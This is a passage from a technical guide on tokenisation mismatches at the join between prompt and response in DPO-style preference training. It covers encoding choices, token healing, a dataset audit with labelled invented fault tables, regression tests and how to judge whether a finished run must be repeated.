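Identical tokens represent identical text, so scoring starts at the same character in both sequences, no matter how many tokens a merge has absorbed. In the "processin" example, the token lists match through " language", so the score includes " processing" for the chosen response and " process" and "in" for the rejected one.

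Including the prompt's own token list in the comparison keeps the cut from moving into the responses when both begin with the same word. Identical opening tokens cancel in DPO, but leaving them out would change the divisor in a loss that averages over tokens. Including the prompt's list also keeps the token that crosses the boundary in the score when both responses merge with the prompt in the same way, such as when both start with a newline after "Answer:".

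The drawback is that the score includes a little of the prompt. In DPO the comparison stays fair because both sequences contain the same extra characters. SimPO, however, divides by the number of tokens, and those characters may take two tokens in one sequence but merge with the start of the response in the other. ORPO's fine-tuning term would also train the model to write the end of the prompt.

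The cut for a response can change depending on which other response it is paired with. If a dataset contains several pairs drawn from five ranked responses to the same prompt, a reference score stored for a response in one pair may be wrong in another. Using a single cut for all five responses avoids this. The software should also stop if the cut moves back by more than a few tokens, because a large move suggests that the prompts differ for some other reason, such as a duplicate BOS token.

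### Fixing a special token at the join

1. End every prompt with a special token.
2. Start each response directly after it, with no ordinary text in between.
3. Encode either way and check that both methods give the same list.

Tokenisers separate special tokens from the surrounding text before applying any merges, so no ordinary token can cross one. Encoding the prompt and response separately therefore gives the same tokens as encoding them together, even in Chinese, in code and with a tokeniser that merges across spaces. The exceptions are special tokens that strip neighbouring whitespace and tokenisers that add a space to a response when it is encoded on its own, so the last step is necessary.

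Many chat formats nearly meet this condition. In the Qwen2.5 conversation that Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) prints, the assistant's header consists of the special token 151644, the word "assistant" (77091) and a newline (198). The answer "4." follows as tokens 19 and 13. The prompt therefore ends with an ordinary newline, which could merge with a newline at the start of a response. Aya-expanse's template, by contrast, ends the prompt with a special token.

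Developers can add a special token to a format that has none, but the model must then learn what the token means, and every server has to send it. This is reasonable for a new chat format. For a model that completes unfinished lines of code, every request would need a marker at the cursor.

### Reusing the tokens that the model generated

Preference data often contains responses that a language model wrote. The software that generated them had the exact token IDs, but most datasets store only the text. If the model in training uses the same tokeniser, those IDs are a further option:

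1. Save the prompt's IDs as the model received them.
2. Save the IDs of each response as the model generated them, including the end token.
3. Join the saved lists and mask the prompt's part.

Hugging Face calls this "token-in, token-out" and recommends it for reinforcement learning, with the rule that software should never re-encode decoded tokens. Decoding loses information because several token sequences can give the same text. For instance, a model may generate "he" and "llo", although the tokeniser would encode "hello" as a single token. If the software stores the text and encodes it again, training updates the probability of a token that the model never chose.

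The problem is most likely in agents, models that call tools such as a calculator. The software has to decode the model's output to check for a tool call. Rendering the whole conversation again can then also change the text itself, such as the spaces in a tool call's arguments or the capital letter in "False". Hugging Face avoids this by keeping one growing list of token IDs and using the decoded text only to run the tool. To add the tool's result, the software renders a dummy conversation with and without the result and appends the extra tokens. This works only if the template leaves the earlier tokens unchanged when a tool result follows. Of the 19 model families Hugging Face tested, only the original Qwen3 failed this requirement.

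For a preference pair, using the saved IDs guarantees identical prompt tokens if both responses came from the same saved prompt. It also means that training compares sequences the model produces. However, the case for saved IDs is weaker here than in reinforcement learning. Methods such as GRPO compare the probability of each sampled token before and after an update, so re-encoding undermines the calculation. DPO accepts any fixed pair of responses, so canonical tokens are also a legitimate choice.

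Saved token IDs can do harm if only one response has them. For example, the rejected response may be the model's own and keep its generated tokens, while the chosen one comes from a person and gets canonical tokens. Any unusual split would then appear only in the rejected response, and DPO would train against the split along with the answer. In that case, it is better to encode the text of both responses in the same way. The same applies after anyone has edited a response.

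When an agent summarises its own history, Hugging Face advises treating everything up to the last edit as the prompt, because the model did not generate the edited version. Both responses must then follow the edited history. TRL's fine-tuning trainer accepts datasets of token IDs with ready-made labels, but the DPO manual describes only text and lists of messages, so a DPO project may need its own preparation code.

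### Matching the server or the training text

When the join is unsafe and can't be moved, separate and joint encoding prepare the model for different situations. For example, when a code editor sends "def main()" to a server, the server encodes the prompt alone. The model therefore receives the closing bracket without the colon and has to write the colon next.

Separate encoding trains the model on exactly this step. Joint encoding merges the brackets and the colon into one token, so the training signal falls on the position before the brackets. In use, the model starts writing after that position. It may therefore have learned to prefer the right line of code but not apply that preference after the prompt it receives.

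The argument for joint encoding is that encoding the brackets alone makes a following colon artificially improbable. Guidance's *The Art of Prompt Design* gives a similar example with web addresses, in which training text encodes "://" as token 1358, but a prompt that stops after the colon ends in token 27. This argument does not apply to models trained with subword regularisation, which randomly splits words in non-canonical ways.

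With separate encoding, part of DPO training goes toward correcting this artificial probability. Joint encoding avoids this and brings the reference model's scores closer to the likelihood of the text.

The choice should depend on how the model will receive its prompts. Separate encoding has the stronger case if users will regularly send prompts that end mid-token and the server will encode them without correction. If the unsafe join is only an accident of the dataset, such as a trailing space that no user will type, training on it gains nothing, and the best remedy is to clean the text. Joint encoding with a cut at the shared prefix is the alternative when the text cannot be changed or when the server repairs the end of the prompt before the model continues.

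### Token healing

Guidance's token healing is the best-known repair of this kind. It works while the model is in use:

1. Encode the prompt and remove its last token, remembering the text that the token stood for.
2. Run the model on the remaining tokens.
3. For the next token, allow only vocabulary entries that begin with the removed text.
4. Let the model continue freely.

For a prompt that ends in "http:", the software removes the colon and allows every token that starts with a colon. This includes "://", so the model can write the address as it appeared in training. With "The answer is ", it removes the final space and allows " forty" as well as the space alone.

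Preference training can use the same idea by removing the last prompt token from both sequences and scoring everything after that point in the joint encoding. Step 3 divides each token's probability by the total probability of the allowed tokens, but this total is the same for both responses and cancels in DPO. If a merge changes only the prompt's last token, cutting at the shared prefix therefore gives the same margin. A trainer that cuts there works well with a server that uses token healing.

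Removing one token from the end of the prompt may not be enough. If the prompt ends with the tokens " process" and "in", token healing removes "in" and allows "ing" as the next token. But " process" followed by "ing" is also an unusual sequence, so the software would have to remove both " process" and "in". No fixed number is safe for every tokeniser, because a long word may be split into many tokens until its last letter is added.

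The rule in step 3 can also exclude the correct token. The first token of the German compound *Eigelb* is " E", but if a tokeniser encodes the unfinished prompt " Ei" as one token, healing removes that token and then allows only tokens that begin with " Ei", which excludes " E". A more careful version would also allow tokens that match only the beginning of the removed text and apply the rest of the constraint to the next token.

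### Conditioning on the text itself

Exact methods avoid choosing a single tokenisation. Vieira and colleagues convert a model over tokens into one over characters, and Hayase and colleagues do the same for bytes. Bytes are the safer unit for some languages, because a character can consist of several bytes and a BPE token can end partway through it.

Let $P(s)$ be the probability that the text the model writes begins with the string $s$. Many token sequences can produce such a text. To count each possibility once, the calculation uses sequences that cover $s$, meaning that their text begins with $s$ but would no longer reach its end without the last token. With $C(s)$ as the set of these sequences,

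$$P(s) = \sum_{c \in C(s)} \pi(c), \qquad P(r \mid p) = \frac{P(p + r)}{P(p)}$$

The last token of a covering sequence may extend beyond $s$, so a token that crosses the join needs no special rule.

In the invented example with the tokens A, B and AB, the text "AB" has a probability of 0.3001. If only A and AB begin with the letter A, $P(\text{"A"})$ is 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40, so the letter B follows A with probability of about 0.75. Encoding the prompt and response separately would use 0.001 instead.

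A long text has too many possible tokenisations to add up all their probabilities in practice, so Vieira and colleagues offer approximate algorithms alongside exact ones. Hayase and colleagues consider only canonical sequences, since the others are so improbable, and their pair-by-pair test lets the software discard most candidates early. The remaining candidates usually share all but their last few tokens, so they form a tree with one long trunk and a few branches at the end. For each possible next byte, the software adds up the probabilities of the branches that agree with it.

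DPO needs little of this because the term $P(p)$ is the same for both responses and cancels, leaving only the probabilities of the two complete texts. A complete text with its end token has only one canonical tokenisation, the joint encoding. If the other tokenisations have negligible probability, cutting the joint encodings at their shared prefix therefore gives nearly the exact text-based margin with the usual amount of computation.

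The approximation depends on the model continuing to avoid non-canonical sequences. Training under separate encoding can weaken the approximation because it may make those sequences more probable. Exact methods remain useful for losses that score a response on its own, where $P(p)$ doesn't cancel, and for serving, where the text after the prompt isn't known in advance.

### Decision table

| Situation | Procedure | What to check |
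|---|---|---|
| The cut can move to a safe place in the text | Move it, then use separate or joint encoding | Both give the same tokens |
| The prompt ends with a special token | Separate or joint encoding | The tokeniser neither strips nor adds whitespace at the join |
| The chat header ends with a newline or a word | Joint encoding cut at the prompt's token count | Both sequences begin with the prompt's own tokens |
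| Unsafe cuts are rare and the pairs are expendable | Joint encoding cut at the prompt's token count, dropping every mismatch | The dropped pairs do not all come from one source |
| The cut must stay, and the server encodes the prompt alone | Separate encoding | The tokeniser adds no space to the response |
| The cut must stay, and the server uses token healing or an exact method | Joint encoding cut at the shared prefix | The cut moves back by only a few tokens |
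| The loss averages over tokens or includes a fine-tuning term, and the cut must stay | Separate encoding | Neither response starts with a far less probable token than the other |
| The model generated both responses, and their IDs survive | Reuse of the generated IDs | Both have the same prompt IDs, and nobody has edited the text |
| Only one response has its generated IDs | Encode the text of both by one of the other procedures | No saved IDs remain in either sequence |
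| An older trainer moves the cut back by one token | Replace the rule, or drop pairs with a mismatch | Neither sequence needed the move |

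## Testing a preference dataset before training

Most boundary faults are visible in the token IDs, so a developer can find them without running a model. The developer should check the arrays that the trainer will pass to the model, because a separate script that re-encodes the text may use different settings.

These arrays may not exist until just before the model receives them. In training code hosted by Hugging Face, the collator, a function that assembles examples into batches, finds the start of the response by counting the prompt's tokens. A dataset saved before this step has no response mask to check. The forum thread *SFTTrainerflags blocks assistant_only_loss=True* warns that a trainer can run without errors while scoring the wrong tokens. The warning is about ordinary fine-tuning, but it also applies to preference training.

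### The audit

In the pseudocode below, `encode` adds no special tokens, `prompt_text` is the prompt as the chat template renders it, and `spans` gives the character positions where each token starts and ends.

```
for each pair:
    J = length(prompt_text)
    prompt_alone = encode(prompt_text)

    for side in (chosen, rejected):
        ids, mask = the trainer's arrays, without padding
        k = index of the first scored token     # if none, report "empty"
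        joint, spans = encode(prompt_text + response_text[side])
        separate = prompt_alone + encode(response_text[side])

        prompt_ids[side] = ids[:k]
        differs[side]    = (joint != separate)
        crosses[side]    = any span with start < J < end
        bos[side]        = positions of BOS in ids
        first[side]      = decode(ids[k])
        start_ok[side]   = (length(decode(ids[:k])) == J)

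    prompts_equal = (prompt_ids[chosen] == prompt_ids[rejected])
    save the results with the pair's source and language
```

If the tokeniser adds a BOS token that is not in the text, the audit should drop that token before measuring the decoded length.

The audit calls the tokeniser five times per pair and needs no GPU, so it can cover the whole dataset. A clean sample is weaker evidence than a clean full audit, because if 500 random pairs contain no fault, the true fault rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, or 60 pairs in 10,000.

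| Check | Sign of a fault | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt IDs | The chosen and rejected lists differ | Errors common to both, such as a BOS token doubled in each |
| Joint and separate encoding | The two lists differ | A wrong mask, or a doubled space that gives the same tokens either way |
| Crossing tokens | A token starts before the join and ends after it | A space that the tokeniser adds when it encodes a response alone |
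| BOS tokens | The count or a position is wrong for the model | A duplicated system message or role marker |
| First scored token | It starts before or after the join | Two different tokenisations of the same prompt text |

Under any procedure, it is an error if the prompt token IDs differ between the chosen and rejected sequences, or if scoring starts at a different character in each. It is only a warning if a token crosses the join between prompt and response, or if joint and separate encoding give different tokens, because the developer may have deliberately chosen separate encoding at an unsafe join. If the sequences are cut at the end of their shared prefix, the first scored token may start before the join, but it must start at the same character in both sequences.

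### Errors in the audit itself

Some tokenisers trim their character positions so that a token's span leaves out its leading space. If the prompt in "The answer is forty-two" includes the space after "is", it ends at position 14. The full span of " forty" runs from 13 to 19 and crosses that boundary, but the trimmed span starts at 14 and appears not to cross it. Comparing the joint encoding of prompt and response with their separate encodings still finds the merge. A developer can test for trimming by encoding " a" and checking whether the span starts at 1 rather than 0.

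Decoding a single token can also hide a space. *Tokenization Gotchas* decodes Llama-2's two opening-bracket tokens, 518 and 29961, one at a time, and they look the same. The audit should therefore save the first scored token's ID along with its text.

The mask's position depends on the software. Cerebras's code fills the prompt's positions with the padding ID instead of −100, and it shifts the labels by one place, so each position holds the ID of the next token. The first scored label then sits at index $k-1$. An audit that ignores the shift would report every response as starting one token early.

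The BOS check needs the expected count for each model, which is one for Llama 3.1 and zero for Qwen2.5. A reader of *Gotchas in Tokenizer Behavior Every Developer Should Know* posted a script that tests a tokeniser on one sentence and one conversation. For the sentence, it checks only whether a BOS token is present, so two would pass. It finds duplicates in the conversation by comparing the result of rendering and encoding in one call with the result of using two separate calls. The script is a useful first check of the tokeniser's settings, but it does not read a dataset.

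Saving the first few token IDs is safer than only counting BOS tokens. If a tokeniser has no BOS token, Cerebras's code puts the end-of-sequence token in front of the prompt instead. A BOS count of zero would look correct for Qwen2.5, even though the sequence starts with a token that the template did not add.

Some sequences have no scored tokens. By default, Hugging Face's DPO trainer keeps the first 1,024 tokens of a sequence, so a prompt of that length or more leaves no room for a response. Both responses then have a log-probability of zero, and the pair adds log 2 to the loss but contributes no gradient.

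The audit can decode the last scored token in the same way to find responses that a character limit cut off mid-word. Xu and colleagues found that, after " natural language", a Llama 3.2 model gave " processing" a probability of 0.788 but " processin" only 1.35 × 10⁻⁵. The missing letter lowered the log-probability by 11 nats, as much as many faults at the join do.

### Fault rates by label

The total number of faults matters less than how they divide between chosen and rejected responses, because faults that are more common in one group push the model in a consistent direction. The results should show this division for each language and each source, meaning the person or model that wrote the response. The two responses in a pair may come from different sources.

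The audit needs a separate row for each programming language. With Gemma's tokeniser, Xu and colleagues found that 16 per cent of punctuation boundaries in Go and 33 per cent in PHP fell inside a token. With Llama 3's tokeniser, the rates were 56 per cent for Go and 53 per cent for PHP. Because the order of the languages reversed, an audit with one tokeniser is a poor guide to the same dataset under another.

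The following table shows invented results for 10,000 pairs. It counts the pairs in which a token crosses the boundary between the prompt and one or both responses when prompt and response are encoded together.

| Source | Pairs | Chosen only | Rejected only | Both | Rate in chosen | Rate in rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English chat, written by people | 4,000 | 16 | 20 | 4 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
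| English chat, written by models | 3,000 | 21 | 18 | 9 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Chinese text | 2,000 | 60 | 50 | 120 | 9.0% | 8.5% |
| Python code | 1,000 | 301 | 10 | 9 | 31.0% | 1.9% |
| All | 10,000 | 398 | 98 | 142 | 5.4% | 2.4% |

Overall, 638 pairs (6.4 per cent) have a fault on at least one side. This would be much less worrying if the faults were unrelated to the label, but the last row shows that chosen responses have more than twice as many faults as rejected ones. It does not show where the difference comes from.

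The Chinese pairs have a high fault rate, but the faults show no clear tendency to fall in either chosen or rejected responses. Of the 110 pairs with a fault on one side only, 60 have it in the chosen response and 50 in the rejected one. If faults were equally likely on either side, the two counts would typically differ by about 10, the square root of 110. The 120 pairs with faults on both sides need a further check, because their prompts still match only if both responses merge with the prompt into the same token.

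In the Python data, only the chosen response has the crossing token in 301 pairs, and only the rejected response has it in 10. The difference is 291, whereas chance would typically produce a difference of about 18. A rule that picked the response with the crossing token, and guessed when neither or both had one, would identify the chosen response in about 65 per cent of the Python pairs without reading any of the code. In the rest of the dataset, the counts are 97 and 88, a difference well within chance. The developer should therefore start with the Python data, even though it makes up only a tenth of the dataset.

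Small sources need more caution. If a source has only five one-sided faults, all five will fall on the same side by chance one time in 16. An audit that covers dozens of sources will probably find a few such cases.

### Identical responses and the first margin

Some faults are easier to find by running the model. For example, a developer can copy every chosen response into the rejected column and run the result through the whole pipeline. The first line of the loss code Lambert gives subtracts the model's log-probability for the rejected response from its log-probability for the chosen one. When the responses are identical, this difference and the margin should both be zero for every pair.

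Before training, the model and the reference usually have the same weights, so the margin is zero even if the pipeline has added an extra BOS token to one column. To detect the extra token, the developer should check the model's own difference between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities before the code subtracts the reference's difference, or use a reference with different weights.

This test detects any step that treats the two columns differently, such as a script that strips whitespace from only one. It cannot detect a merge that affects only one response in a real pair, because identical responses merge with the prompt in the same way. The test also needs an explicit prompt, since software cannot infer the prompt from two identical texts.

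Swapping the chosen and rejected columns extends the test to real pairs. Each response should have the same log-probability as before the swap, and every margin should change sign.

If the model starts as a copy of its reference, the margin on the original data should be zero before the first update. A nonzero margin can mean that someone precomputed the reference log-probabilities with different tokens, a different mask or an older template, or loaded the wrong reference model. The test misses faults that affect the model and its reference equally, which include most faults at the boundary between prompt and response.

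By default, Hugging Face's trainer logs only every ten steps, so it doesn't record this first value. In an example log from a DPO tutorial by walkinglabs, the margin had already reached 0.34 by step 15. Turning on `logging_first_step` records the value before the model has changed.

The logged margin is also an average, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. If half the pairs start with a margin of 0.5 and the other half with −0.5, the average margin is zero, but the loss is 0.724 instead of 0.693. Saving every pair's margin and checking the largest positive and negative values is better.

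Rounding can keep a correct margin slightly away from zero, especially since Hugging Face's trainer uses 16-bit numbers by default. The developer can measure this effect by scoring the same pairs twice with different batch sizes. *Common Pitfalls*, in the manual for the reinforcement learning library verl-omni, describes a similar check on the ratio between new and old probabilities, which should average 1 at the first step. In one bug, the ratio was consistently below 1 because the software stored intermediate results at too low a precision. A small deviation that always has the same sign is therefore worth investigating, even when rounding seems a likely explanation.

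### Log-probability by position

A plot of the model's log-probabilities can show whether the first scored token is unusual. The developer averages the log-probability at each position, counting from the first scored token, and draws separate lines for chosen and rejected responses. A sharp dip at the first position suggests that the prompt and response were encoded separately and joined at an unsafe boundary. Log-probabilities close to zero at the first few positions suggest that scoring starts inside the assistant's header, which a chat model can predict almost perfectly.

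Xu and colleagues give a rough idea of how deep the dip can be. They asked models to repeat a sentence and supplied the start of the repetition, which ended at a word boundary inside a token. They compared the log-probability of the correct next token after this prompt with that of the whole token crossing the word boundary, after a prompt shortened to the previous token boundary. The first was typically about 7 nats lower, meaning the probability was about a thousandth as large. The gap did not shrink in larger models, and in Chinese it was about 9 nats.

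Their task made the correct continuation obvious, but a preference response can begin in many ways, so its first token is often hard to predict even when the encoding is correct. A modest dip is therefore weak evidence of an encoding error. An average can also hide a serious fault in a small part of the data. If 3 per cent of responses have a gap of 7 nats, the average at position zero falls by only 0.21 nats.

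Plotting the lowest 1 per cent of values at each position would reveal such a group. The developer can also run Xu and colleagues' comparison on the pairs the audit flagged, to separate the effect of the encoding from the ordinary uncertainty of an opening word. Neither method can detect a crossing token that the mask has hidden, because position zero then holds an ordinary token from later in the response.

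### Comparing training with serving

A prompt should have the same token IDs in training as in use, from the first token to the point where the response begins. To test this, the developer sends a sample of training prompts to the inference server as ordinary messages, records the IDs that the server passes to the model, and compares them with the training IDs.

*Tokenization Gotchas* recommends decoding the IDs just before the model processes them. This reveals losses that comparing the text before encoding would miss, such as the newline that disappears in the Mistral example. Comparing the IDs directly also finds different tokens that look the same when decoded.

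The sample should include long conversations and tool calls. For example, if the trainer uses Hugging Face's corrected Qwen3 template and the server uses the original, their prompts will match in simple conversations but differ once a tool result follows a tool call.

A match shows only that training and serving produce the same tokens. Both may still add the BOS token twice, and the comparison does not check the responses or their labels. A mismatch can be intentional, for example when the server uses token healing.

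### Regression tests for later versions

A dataset that passes today can fail after someone updates the tokeniser, the chat template or the training library. The library's own tests may not catch this. In a 2025 version of TRL's tests, Hugging Face replaced the tokeniser with a stand-in that returns fixed IDs for "The sky is", " blue" and " green", so no merge can occur. Other tests train a tiny Qwen model with its real tokeniser, but they typically check only that training produces a loss and changes the parameters, so a trainer with a wrong mask would pass them.

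A project therefore needs its own small set of difficult pairs, which it runs through the real tokeniser and the full pipeline:

| Test case | Expected result |
|---|---|
| "The sky is" with " blue." and " green." | Equal prompt IDs, and scoring starts at the space |
| "The answer is " with "42" and "forty-two" | The stored IDs, or an error if the project rejects unsafe joins |
| "def main()" with ":" and " -> None:" | The same, for a merge in code |
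| A chat response that starts with a newline | The newline survives or disappears, as in the stored result |
| A conversation with several turns and a tool result | The prompt is the same alone and with each response |
| A prompt longer than the token limit | A warning or an error, not an empty response |
| The same response in both columns | Equal IDs, masks and log-probabilities |

The test should store the exact token IDs and the position of the first scored token. If the template inserts a date, the test should use a fixed one. When an update changes an ID, a person can decide whether the change was intended before accepting the new result. The project should also run Hugging Face's `is_chat_template_prefix_preserving` on each new template.

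The last case in the table works with a tiny model, because two identical sequences should get the same log-probability whatever the weights are. The plot by position requires the real model, so it belongs in the checks before each major run, not in a test that runs after every code change.

Fixed examples cannot represent every pair in a large dataset, so after a change to the tokeniser or template, the developer should repeat the full audit and compare the fault rate for each label with the earlier one. A library update can also change the tokens, even if the tokeniser and template stay the same. For example, Hugging Face plans to remove the option to keep the end of a long sequence in TRL version 2.0.0, so projects that use this option will have to cut long sequences differently.

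Precomputed reference log-probabilities need the same protection. The project can store them with the tokeniser version, a hash of the template and a hash of each pair's IDs and mask. The trainer can then exit at startup if the version or any hash has changed, which prevents it from using old log-probabilities with new tokens.

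## Deciding whether an affected run must be repeated

If an audit finds a boundary fault only after training has finished, the developer must choose between using the model and paying for a second run. Researchers have measured how much an unsafe join distorts a model's predictions, but apparently not how much it changes the result of preference training, so the decision depends partly on judgement.

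### Predictions after a prompt that ends inside a token

The main measurements come from Xu and colleagues, who built prompts that look complete to a reader but end inside a token. For Chinese and German, they took sentences from FLORES, a translation corpus, and used word-splitting software to find every word boundary that falls inside a token. For code, they took 300 problems from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and looked for punctuation marks that end inside a token. In each test, the model had to continue repeating the text from one of these places, so only one continuation was correct.

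They also ran each test with the prompt shortened to the previous token boundary. The table gives a selection of the results.

| Model and text | Tests | Fall in log-probability (nats) | Correct, prompt ends between tokens | Correct, prompt ends inside a token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, Chinese | 2,304 | 7.49 | 93.9% | 15.4% |
| Hunyuan-4B, Chinese | 3,551 | 7.04 | 94.0% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, German | 493 | 6.61 | 89.5% | 16.4% |
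| OLMo 2 7B, German | 491 | 3.65 | 85.2% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, code | 5,223 | 7.53 | 88.5% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 5,863 | 6.83 | 99.2% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B, code | 2,325 | 2.26 | 99.6% | 4.0% |

The paper's main figure, a fall of three orders of magnitude (about 7 nats), fits the Chinese results and most of the code results. The fall was smaller in German for OLMo 2 (a factor of 38) and in code for Gemma 3 (a factor of about 10). The paper also mentions a fall of four orders of magnitude for Chinese, which only a separate translation test reached, at 9.59 nats for Qwen3-32B.

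Gemma 3 had the smallest fall in log-probability but the largest fall in accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which token ranks first. A preference loss uses log-probabilities, so the fall in log-probability is the better guide to what enters training.

Repeating a given text is an artificial task. When Xu and colleagues asked for translations instead, Qwen3-32B's accuracy in Chinese fell from about 51 to 16 per cent. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones from the same family. The suggested explanation, which the experiments did not test, is that a larger model has learned more exactly how its tokeniser splits words, so after a fragment of a word it gives the rest of that word a lower probability.

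Hayase and colleagues cut 100,000 English documents at random characters and asked OLMo2-1B to predict the next character. It was right 29.5 per cent of the time, and 81.6 per cent of the time when an exact byte-level method handled the end of the prompt. The method reduced the loss from 6.94 bits per character to 0.87, close to the model's 0.85 when predicting whole tokens. In Chinese, with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it reduced the loss from 5.47 bits to 3.43. A random cut in English text lands inside a word about 80 per cent of the time, so these results are weak evidence about ordinary preference datasets, whose prompts rarely stop mid-word. Xu and colleagues found that up to 25 per cent of Chinese word boundaries fell inside a token. Their survey is closer to real text, but it counts all word boundaries, not only those where prompts end.

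### How well the repairs work

Both groups tested token healing and the exact byte-level method. The first three columns show Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the repetition task, and the last two show the smaller models' accuracy at predicting the next character.

| Repair | Chinese, repetition | German, repetition | Code, repetition | English, next character | Chinese, next character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
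| None | 15.4% | 16.4% | 5.1% | 29.5% | 32.8% |
| Token healing (one token back) | 99.1% | 83.2% | 94.1% | 71.6% | 49.2% |
| Two tokens back | not tested | not tested | not tested | 76.3% | 49.6% |
| Four tokens back | not tested | not tested | not tested | 75.4% | 49.0% |
| Exact method | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81.6% | 52.7% |

Going back four tokens worked slightly worse than going back two. Hayase and colleagues suspect this is because the model then rewrites the end of the prompt in unusual tokens. In German, token healing did worse than stopping the prompt at the previous token boundary, which gave 89.5 per cent. The exact method needed only 0.65 to 1.17 extra passes through the model per prompt on the repetition tests.

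These repairs work while the model is in use and can't undo anything it learned in training, but they do help with diagnosis. If a finished model writes badly after unsafe prompts, the developer can give the same prompts to the model from before preference training. If that model makes the same mistakes, the cause is probably the way the server encodes the prompt, and repeating the training run with the same server would not help.

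None of these experiments measured learning. A 7-nat gap present in both the model and its reference cancels in the DPO loss at the first step, but the experiments don't show how training changes it afterwards. The multiple-choice tests in *Mind the Gap* didn't measure learning either. In those tests, the effect of moving one space shrank from 2.5 points to a statistically insignificant 0.5 when Llama 3.1 8B reasoned before answering.

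### Evidence from training

Searches of arXiv found no controlled comparison of boundary handling in DPO or a related preference method. The searches did not cover blogs or code repositories, which may contain informal comparisons.

Developers take precautions against mismatched tokens in reinforcement learning. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a training system for agents in which the server keeps the token IDs from earlier turns. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) cuts the model's output after "<answer", before the closing bracket, because the bracket could merge with whatever follows. Xu and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3's developers randomly split some punctuation tokens in training to reduce the problem, but published no comparison of training with and without the splitting.

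The closest experiment is in Dong and Qin (2026), *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, which studied reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer. They took answers that a model had already written, split some tokens in two without changing the text, and compared the resulting update with the update on the original tokens. For comparison, they also measured how far the update moved when they replaced the whole batch with a different one.

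When a small Qwen model was learning three-digit addition, splitting one random token per answer (about one in 25) shifted the update 0.56 times as far as changing the batch did. The ratio was 0.72 for splitting the earliest possible token and 0.43 for the latest. A boundary fault affects the start of a response, so 0.72 is the most relevant figure. The shifts from early splits also pointed partly in the same direction from batch to batch, so they could add up over a run.

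Dong and Qin then trained 18 pairs of models on school mathematics problems, splitting a tenth of the tokens for one model in each pair. The model with the original tokens scored higher in 14 pairs. Its average lead across all 18 was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.2 to 3.8. Their original plan excluded pairs in which the model with the original tokens scored below 10 per cent, which would have raised the lead to 2.9 points and put the whole interval above zero. They prefer the result for all 18 pairs because the exclusion removes cases in which the original tokens did badly.

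The experiment altered a tenth of all tokens, far more than a boundary fault usually does, and the average effect was still too small to distinguish from zero. But it split tokens at random positions, regardless of whether the answer was good. In a preference dataset, the fault can be correlated with the preference label, so a small effect in the experiment doesn't guarantee a small one in DPO.

An older experiment on supervised fine-tuning found clearer harm. In *Tokenization Consistency Matters for Generative Models on Extractive NLP Tasks*, Sun, Qi and colleagues (2022) trained BART, an early text-generation model, to answer questions by copying words from a passage. The year 1912, for example, was one token in the passage, where a space preceded it, but two tokens when the software encoded the answer alone. About 96 per cent of the answers in one training set, SQuAD, had such a mismatch.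 Using the passage's tokens for the answer raised the average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, from 47.8 to 49.5 on seven other datasets. Each score was the average of three runs with different random seeds.

The gain was 3.3 points with a second training set and less than 1 point with a third. The mismatch is especially harmful when the model copies an answer from the passage, because it has to write the answer in tokens that do not appear there. Preference data has this problem only where short responses quote their prompts.

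### Judging a finished run

The developer first needs the token IDs and masks that the run actually used, which may require the old versions of the tokeniser, template and training library. The audit then shows which fault occurred. The type matters more than the number of affected pairs:

| Fault | Effect on the run | First verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The same extra or missing token in both prompts | Cancels in DPO, but changes the prompt format | Keep, and test the format that the server sends |
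| Different prompt tokens before the two responses | Gives the responses different contexts | Repeat if the difference follows the label |
| The mask hides the start of one response | Removes part of the comparison | Depends on length and label |
| Separate encoding at an unsafe join | Makes the first response token artificially improbable | Keep if the server encodes the prompt in the same way |
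| No scored tokens in either response | The pair contributes nothing to DPO | Keep, unless the run lost too much data |

**Rate and label.** The success rate of guessing the chosen response from the fault alone combines the two. If $n_c$ pairs have the fault only in the chosen response and $n_r$ only in the rejected one, out of $n$ pairs, the expected rate is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{|n_c - n_r|}{2n}$$

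In the invented audit of 10,000 pairs, this is only 51.5 per cent for the whole dataset but 65 per cent for the Python code. A developer whose users write Python should use the Python figure.

A single faulty token has less influence in a longer response. Suppose its log-probability rises by 5 nats relative to the reference and every other token's rises by 0.05. The faulty token accounts for 96 per cent of the total gain in a response of five tokens and 17 per cent in a response of 500, which is still a lot for one token. If the prompt tokens differ, a longer response does not dilute the error, because every response token follows the altered prompt.

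**Kind of loss.** Plain DPO sums the tokens' log-probabilities, so those 5 nats add 0.5 to the margin at $\beta = 0.1$, whatever the response's length. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used a length-normalised DPO loss, with $\beta$ at 5 for most of its models. Under that loss, the same token would add 5 to the margin in a five-token response but only 0.05 in a 500-token response. Short responses therefore need much more caution under a length-normalised loss with a high $\beta$. Prompt errors shared by both responses also may not cancel under such a loss.

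Changing the server to match the training format can take less work than repeating the run. The model then receives the kind of prompt it trained on, even if the format is odd. For example, if the training prompts began with two BOS tokens, the server can send two as well. But it cannot reproduce a prompt token that changed in the training data because of the response that followed, since the response does not exist yet when the server tokenizes the prompt.

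No study supports a numerical threshold. As a rule of thumb, a run is safe to keep if either the fault cancels and the model works with the server's format, or the fault affects under 1 per cent of pairs, is unrelated to the label and occurs in long responses. A run needs repeating if the prompts differ within pairs and the difference often reveals the label in a kind of text that matters to users. Cases in between need an experiment to decide.

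### Two invented cases

In the first case, a team has trained Llama 3.1 8B with plain DPO on 50,000 chat pairs, with a typical response length of 400 tokens. The audit finds two BOS tokens at the start of every sequence, while the server sends one. However, the prompts are identical within each pair, scoring starts in the right place and the extra token is unrelated to the label. Peng and colleagues' measurements for the same model family suggest that a duplicate BOS token has only a small effect on prediction.

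The team should keep the model. Before release, they should send it a few hundred prompts, first with one BOS token and then with two. If the answers are clearly better with two, the server can send two.

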